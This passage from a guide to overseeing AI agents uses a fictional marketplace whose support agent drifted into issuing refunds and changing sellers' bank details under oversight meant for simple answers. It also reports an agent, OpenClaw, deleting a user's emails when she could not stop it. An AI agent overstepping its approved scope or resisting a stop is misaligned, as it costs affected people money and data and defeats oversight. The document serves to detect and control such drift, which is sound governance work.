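| Approval and hold | 0.6 | €4,800 | 33 hours | €6,100 |
| Approval and confirmation | 0.24 | €1,920 | 73 hours | €4,900 |
| Approval, confirmation and hold | 0.12 | €960 | 73 hours | €3,900 |

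Each month, the hold would make almost 400 honest sellers wait up to a week for a payout, which the table doesn't take into account. On these figures, adding the hold to the other two checks saves €960 a month, or about €2.40 for each seller who waits. The marketplace might reasonably apply the hold only to large payouts or to sellers it couldn't reach by phone.

The figures in the lower rows also hold only if the checks fail independently. An impostor who has taken over a seller's phone and email could defeat both the confirmation and the hold, and might also have a good forged letter. In the worst case, the three checks together would do no better than the best one alone. If the best one is confirmation, which has an assumed success rate of 80%, 0.8 wrong changes would get through each month, at a cost of €6,400. The true monthly cost is probably between €960 and €6,400 if the assumed success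 rates are right.

Refusal remains a serious alternative because the agent doesn't save much. Suppose an employee needs eight minutes to handle a bank change without the agent and five to review the agent's work. Confirmation and the hold are needed either way. The agent then saves 20 hours a month, worth €800. That saving disappears if reviewers are slightly less careful than people who do the work themselves and one more wrong payout goes through every ten months.

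On balance, the marketplace should let an agent prepare bank changes but not make them. It should use a new agent that collects the documents, compares them with the seller's record and lists any discrepancies, without permission to edit accounts. The account system should enforce the remaining conditions:

- It accepts a change only after a named reviewer with fraud training has approved it and an employee has confirmed it with the seller.
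- It applies exactly the account number that the reviewer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one a person approved.
- It doesn't store approvals for later requests, and it keeps the old details if nobody responds.
- It stops all changes for investigation if requests exceed 25 in a day or two sellers name the same account.
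- It holds the first payout to a new account for seven days, at least until the marketplace has measured how well confirmation works.

This resembles the middle tier at Dayos, with extra checks because the marketplace can't easily recover a payout. The original agent can keep answering order-status questions under a sample audit, but refunds need a separate oversight decision.

Before launch, the marketplace should test the arrangement with planted errors and compare the results with those from a group of changes that staff handle alone. If reviewers catch only 40% of wrong changes instead of 70%, the expected loss with all three checks doubles to €1,920 a month. If confirmation calls stop only 40% instead of 80%, the loss triples to €2,880, so the marketplace should test the calls at least as carefully as the reviewers. If staff working alone let fewer wrong changes through, or the agent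 saves them hardly any time, the marketplace should refuse the extension.

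## Reviewing oversight assignments periodically

The arrangement for bank changes depends on figures that will go out of date. Trained reviewers may leave, fraudsters may find a new method, and the number of requests may double. Reopening triggers help only if somebody notices such a change and reports it. A periodic review compares the live agent with its oversight assignment on a fixed date to find changes that nobody reported.

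### The checks and what counts as failure

The reviewer first has to find out which agents exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and periodically reconciling it with those actually running. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about. The reviewer can easily check for unknown agents by listing every login and access key that software uses and asking which agent is behind each one. An agent with no oversight assignment fails the review at once.

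For each remaining agent, she does nine checks using evidence from the whole period since the last review. The failure conditions below are a proposal, and an organisation may want stricter ones for dangerous work.

| Check | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent's log, and the logs of the systems it changed | A type of action that the approved-use record doesn't list, or no complete log |
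| Permissions | Live access settings beside the tools the agent used | A permission outside the record, or one that the agent never used and nobody can justify |
| Remembered approvals | Stored "always allow" rules and the requests that prompted them | A rule that is broader than the original request, has no expiry date or came from someone who has left |
| Model, tools, data, volume and affected people | Version history, connection settings and monthly counts | A difference from the record that nobody assessed, or several small ones that together break an assumption |
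| Dependent systems | Every login that reads the agent's output | A system that acts on the output and isn't in the record |
| Human reviewers | Time per approval and results of planted-error tests | A catch rate below the assumed one, no recent test, or too little time to check a case |
| Incidents, near misses and complaints | Blocked actions, rejected requests and complaints to any team | An event that contradicts an assumption, or one that nobody followed up |
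| Owner | The owner's own confirmation and her current powers | She has left, doesn't know she is the owner or can't order a stop |
| Stop and rollback | A timed trial | The agent keeps acting, the stop takes longer than the record allows, or the rollback leaves harm behind |

For the first check, the reviewer should count every type of action, because a sample can easily miss the rare ones. She also needs the account system's own log, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside the boundary of an agent's monitoring. Many organisations would have trouble producing even the agent's log. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports an August 2026 survey by Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, in which just over 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over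 the previous 30 days.

Besides checking whether an agent uses its permissions, reviewers need to check where those permissions came from. Randolph Barr, the chief information security officer at Cequence Security, suggests asking whether an agent has its own defined access or inherited its creator's. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that almost 11% of respondents to the EMA survey give agents the full permissions of the person who deploys them.

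Evidence of harm may be in another team's files. In seven of the organisations surveyed, the first word of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour most often came from a customer or partner. At the marketplace, a seller with a missing payout would probably write to the payments team, which may not know that an agent can change bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritising cases where a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action. These near misses indicate what might have happened with a weaker check, and they usually outnumber incidents.

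The owner check takes one phone call, but many agents would fail it. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. An owner may also still be in her job but lack authority over the agent's new work, for instance if she runs customer support and the agent now affects payouts.

The reviewer has to test the stop procedure, preferably late in the evening, when fewer people are available. The reviewer records the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, then checks that unfinished jobs don't resume. Summer Yue didn't find out that she couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone until it was deleting her emails. To check the rollback, the reviewer should follow a test action through to the end, including any payout that depends on it.

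### Who should do the review

The reviewer shouldn't belong to the team that benefits from the extension. At the marketplace, the head of support saves staff time when the agent takes on more work, so she has a reason to conclude, perhaps sincerely, that the weekly sample is still enough. As the owner, she should explain the work and answer questions, but someone else should collect the evidence and judge it.

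IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, and cybersecurity teams set security standards and test for weaknesses. A reviewer from internal audit or risk management could then compare what the product team runs with what the leaders permitted. In a small company without such a department, the heads of two teams could review each other's agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with extensive privileges, though an outside firm that hopes to sell the company more agents has a conflict of interest.

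Organisations may find this separation difficult. SecureWorld reports that, in the EMA survey, chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments, while chief security officers have that authority in only 15.8% of organisations. A technology officer who has promised the board more automation may be a poor judge of whether to withdraw some of it.

An independent reviewer can do little without access and authority. She should be able to read the logs and settings without asking the support team, and to order a temporary restriction the same day. She also needs help from someone who knows the work, since an auditor may not see why a change of phone number matters when a change of bank details follows.

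### Setting the frequency and the expiry date

The Australian Signals Directorate calls for regular audits without giving an interval. *Spec*, the unofficial design for detecting agent drift, proposes a quarterly review but doesn't explain why that interval is right. An organisation can choose a better interval by weighing the cost of reviews against the loss from finding an expansion in an agent's work late.

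Suppose reviews take place every T months and each costs C. Unnoticed expansions begin r times a month on average, and each adds a monthly loss of L until a review finds it. If they begin at random times, they last half an interval on average, so:

monthly cost = C/T + r × L × T/2

As reviews become rarer, the first part falls and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when T = √(2C / (r × L)).

Suppose a review takes the marketplace 25 hours and costs €1,000, and an unnoticed expansion starts once every two years. If the expansion leads to wrong answers that cost €400 a month, the best interval between reviews is about 11 months. It is just over three months for refunds, where the loss is €4,500 a month, and about five weeks for bank changes, where the loss is €32,000 a month. Reviewing bank changes every five weeks would cost about €1,600 a month, including the expected loss from late discovery,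 compared with about €8,100 a month for yearly reviews.

The frequency of expansions is a guess, but the review interval depends on its square root, so mistakes in the guess have a smaller effect on the interval. If expansions are four times as common as assumed, the interval should be half as long. A team that adds tools every month should therefore review more often than one whose agent has barely changed in a year, though not in proportion.

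The formula should use the loss that the agent's permissions make possible, which may be much larger than the loss from its approved task. An agent that only answers questions about parcels but could edit seller accounts needs a review every five weeks. The marketplace can lengthen that interval to 11 months by removing the permission, which is usually cheaper.

When an agent's approval has an expiry date, the agent loses its permissions unless someone gives a reason to keep them. This works only if a system enforces the date. The marketplace's stage 1 approval expired on 12 July, but the date was recorded only in a document, so the agent carried on as before.

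An abrupt expiry could leave thousands of buyers without answers, and managers who feared this would be more likely to renew without a review. The marketplace can avoid this by warning the owner a month ahead and limiting the agent to harmless work, such as reading parcel statuses, if nobody renews. The owner could also request one short extension, but a second would require a completed review.

### What the review can decide

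A review can end in six ways, and an agent that does several kinds of work may need a different one for each:

- **Keep.** The use still matches the record, the checks passed and the assumptions hold. The reviewer sets a new expiry date.
- **Tighten.** The use is acceptable but its oversight has become too weak. The organisation might lower a limit, enlarge a sample or add an approval gate.
- **Split the workflow.** One agent does work that needs different kinds of oversight. Each part gets its own permissions, record and owner.
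- **Roll back.** The agent returns to its last approved scope, and people take over the additional work.
- **Suspend.** The agent stops the work in question because the reviewer can't yet tell whether it is safe, for example because the logs are incomplete. The decision needs a deadline, or the suspension may become permanent by neglect.
- **Retire.** Nobody needs the agent, or no affordable oversight is good enough. The organisation revokes its credentials, deletes stored approvals and disconnects the systems that relied on it.

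It is easy to stop using an agent without fully retiring it. EMA found that about 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and its report says many still had credentials and access to live systems. An abandoned agent has no users to complain about it, so a review is one of the few times someone might notice it.

AWS recommends logging each oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. For a periodic review, it makes sense to also record any failed checks and what the organisation did about each. If the organisation keeps an arrangement despite a failed check, the next reviewer can then judge whether the reason was good.

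### Whether periodic review is too slow for agents

An agent can do a great deal of damage between reviews. For example, a review every five weeks would not stop an agent from redirecting 40 payouts overnight. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) argues that most existing controls define in advance what an agent should do, but agents interpret instructions and combine actions in ways nobody planned. It recommends runtime checks, which decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it. In the survey behind the article, 58% of organisations needed five hours or longer to detect and respond to problems.

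The EMA survey seems to support this objection. It covered 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. To decide what an agent may do, 37.6% relied on periodic policy reviews, 34.2% checked authorisation at the moment of action, and 21.3% relied on standing permissions. EMA's report calls the widening gap between what agents may do and what they need to do the "direct mechanism" behind the 65%.

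The survey can't establish that because it gives one incident rate for the whole sample, not a separate rate for each practice. Even separate rates would be hard to interpret, because organisations with runtime checks may detect more violations, have introduced the checks after an incident, or run more agents. The groups are also small. About 76 respondents relied on periodic reviews and 69 on runtime checks, so a difference of up to roughly 16 percentage points between them could be due to chance.

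The sponsor also has an interest in the conclusion. EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, whose chief technology officer described the problem as the "exact blind spot Cequence is built to close" by enforcing authorisation as agents act. This is a reason to be careful with the recommendation to buy what the sponsor sells, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The 65% is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes the 35.6% of respondents who had only a near miss. The other 29.2% suffered a measurable impact. IT Brew describes this as a share of the affected companies, but Infosecurity Magazine's figures indicate that it is a share of all respondents. TechInformed notes that the report doesn't break down the impacts by type or severity, so a trivial disruption may count the same as a large loss. But the third of respondents who knew of no such action may have missed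 some, because many can't reconstruct what their agents did.

More importantly, the survey mostly measured overreach. A company whose manager had assigned bank changes to a support agent could truthfully report no incident. Runtime checks have the same limitation because they compare an attempted action with a policy. At stage 3, the head of support has assigned the work and an engineer has granted the permission, so the check would correctly allow all 400 bank changes a month. Whether a weekly sample is enough oversight for them depends on the size of the losses, the reviewer's catch rate and the people affected, and a single request contains none of this information.

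An organisation needs both runtime checks, which can stop a forbidden action within a fraction of a second, and periodic reviews, which can establish whether the policy still suits the work. Blocked attempts are useful evidence for the next review, and a runtime check can refuse any action whose oversight assignment has expired.

Automated drift alerts, such as those proposed in *Spec*, shorten the time it takes to notice drift between reviews. *Spec* separates hard signals, which are clear departures from the approved baseline, from soft signals, which may have an innocent explanation. The system can respond to a hard signal by blocking the action or disabling the agent. When an agent uses a new tool or reaches unapproved data, someone must begin to assess the alert within 15 to 30 minutes. After a soft signal, such as activity at three times the weekly median, the system slows the agent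 down and asks the owner to investigate. The quarterly review includes weekly counts of both kinds of signal.

An organisation can reopen an oversight decision within days of a hard signal, such as an unexpected bank change, instead of waiting for the next scheduled review. Alerts will still miss gradual change. Volume that grows by 5% a week multiplies almost thirteenfold in a year, but if the system keeps recalculating the median from recent weeks, the volume never comes close to the alert threshold. Someone also has to check whether reviewers still read what they approve, whether the owner has left and whether another department has begun to act on the agent's output, because the baseline in *Spec* doesn't cover these.

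### A review of the marketplace's agent

On 5 October, an internal auditor reviews the marketplace's support agent. She has the stage 1 record from 12 January, and she takes the logs and access settings directly from the systems.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Actions | In September, the agent gave 20,000 answers, issued 3,000 refunds and changed bank details 400 times. The record covers only the answers |
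| Permissions | The agent can issue refunds (since March) and edit seller accounts (since 3 August). An engineer granted both at the head of support's request |
| Remembered approvals | An "always allow" rule, saved when the agent corrected a phone number, covers every edit to a seller account |
| Model, tools, data, volume and affected people | The agent now affects sellers and handles their bank details. It has about 4,600 conversations a week against a limit of 4,000. Staff repeated the tests after a model update in May, but only for order-status answers |
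| Dependent systems | The payout system pays into whatever account the agent enters |
| Human reviewers | The supervisor still reads 100 conversations a week. She has probably seen about 16 of the 800 bank changes and has never taken a planted-error test |
| Complaints | Three sellers have reported missing payouts. The payments team took these for bank delays |
| Owner | The head of support is still in post but has no authority over payouts |
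| Stop and rollback | In a trial at 9 pm, an engineer took 11 hours to switch the agent off, against four hours in the record. Payouts leave at 6 am |

The agent is doing stage 3 work under stage 1 oversight. Under the earlier assumptions, about eight of the bank changes made over two months would be wrong, costing €64,000. The three complaints are a good reason not to wait for a better estimate, although they don't confirm this one.

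The auditor orders the immediate restriction that afternoon. An administrator removes both write permissions and deletes the stored rule. Staff take over refunds and bank changes, while the agent still answers questions about parcels. The payments team holds every unpaid payout to an account the agent entered. Employees then confirm the 800 changes with the sellers, starting with the three complaints and using contact details that were on file before each change. At six minutes per change, this takes 80 hours.

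The head of support objects that most of the changes were correct and that her team has no spare staff. She is probably right on both points. But the correct changes don't show that anyone would have caught the wrong ones, and the marketplace should have known in August how much it would cost to do the work by hand. The finance director, who is responsible for the losses and doesn't manage the support team, decides on 7 October.

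| Work | Decision | Oversight | Owner | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status answers | Keep, with a higher volume limit | The weekly sample of 100, plus a switch that the night shift can use without an engineer | Head of support | Review on 5 April |
| Refunds | Suspend | Staff issue refunds while the auditor checks a random sample of past ones | Head of support | Decision by 19 October |
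| Bank-detail changes | Roll back, then split the workflow | Staff handle them. A separate agent may prepare changes once approval and confirmation have passed their tests | Head of payments | Review on 9 November |

The marketplace keeps the weekly sample for order-status answers because errors there are still frequent and do little harm. Under the formula, the next review of this work could wait 11 months, but the finance director chooses six because the supplier has already changed the model once. For bank changes, the November review takes place even if the new agent hasn't started, since the marketplace also has to know whether staff are letting wrong changes through.

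### How reviews fail

The simplest way for a review to fail is to check documents and not logs. In January, the marketplace wrote a good approved-use record, and a reviewer who read only that would have concluded that the agent was low-risk and had suitable oversight. Barr says that people are usually confident in an agent's access because they know that a policy exists and that colleagues followed a process, so they assume the agent is secure. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents just the access their task required.

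A reviewer can also have too many agents to review. Nearly 40% of the organisations in the survey run more than 20. At 25 hours each, a full quarterly review of 20 agents would take 500 hours, about one person's entire working time for the quarter. If the organisation provides less, the reviewer will start approving renewals in batches, much as tired people approve an agent's commands. AWS lists uniform oversight regardless of risk as an anti-pattern, and the same applies to reviews. A read-only agent with no dependent systems may need only an automated comparison and a short annual check, which leaves time to examine the agents that can move money.

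Some reviews identify the problem but lead to no change. A reviewer might recommend that support "strengthen controls over bank changes" without setting a deadline or naming someone responsible, while the agent keeps its permissions. The auditor at the marketplace avoided this by removing the permissions first. That also gave the head of support a reason to act quickly, because they now had to make a case for getting the automation back.

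The hardest mistake to avoid is approving an extension because it is already in place. By October, the support team has reassigned staff, sellers expect quick changes, and withdrawing the agent looks like a disruption. In August, the same work would have been a proposal that somebody could refuse. Organisations do refuse proposals, and SecureWorld reports that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of those surveyed. A reviewer can regain some of the freedom to refuse by asking whether the organisation would approve the agent today, for this work and with this oversight, if it weren't already running.

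A manager may instead suggest updating the record to match what the agent does. This takes ten minutes and makes most of the failed checks pass, but the supervisor still reads 100 conversations a week, and the next reviewer will have no discrepancy to investigate.
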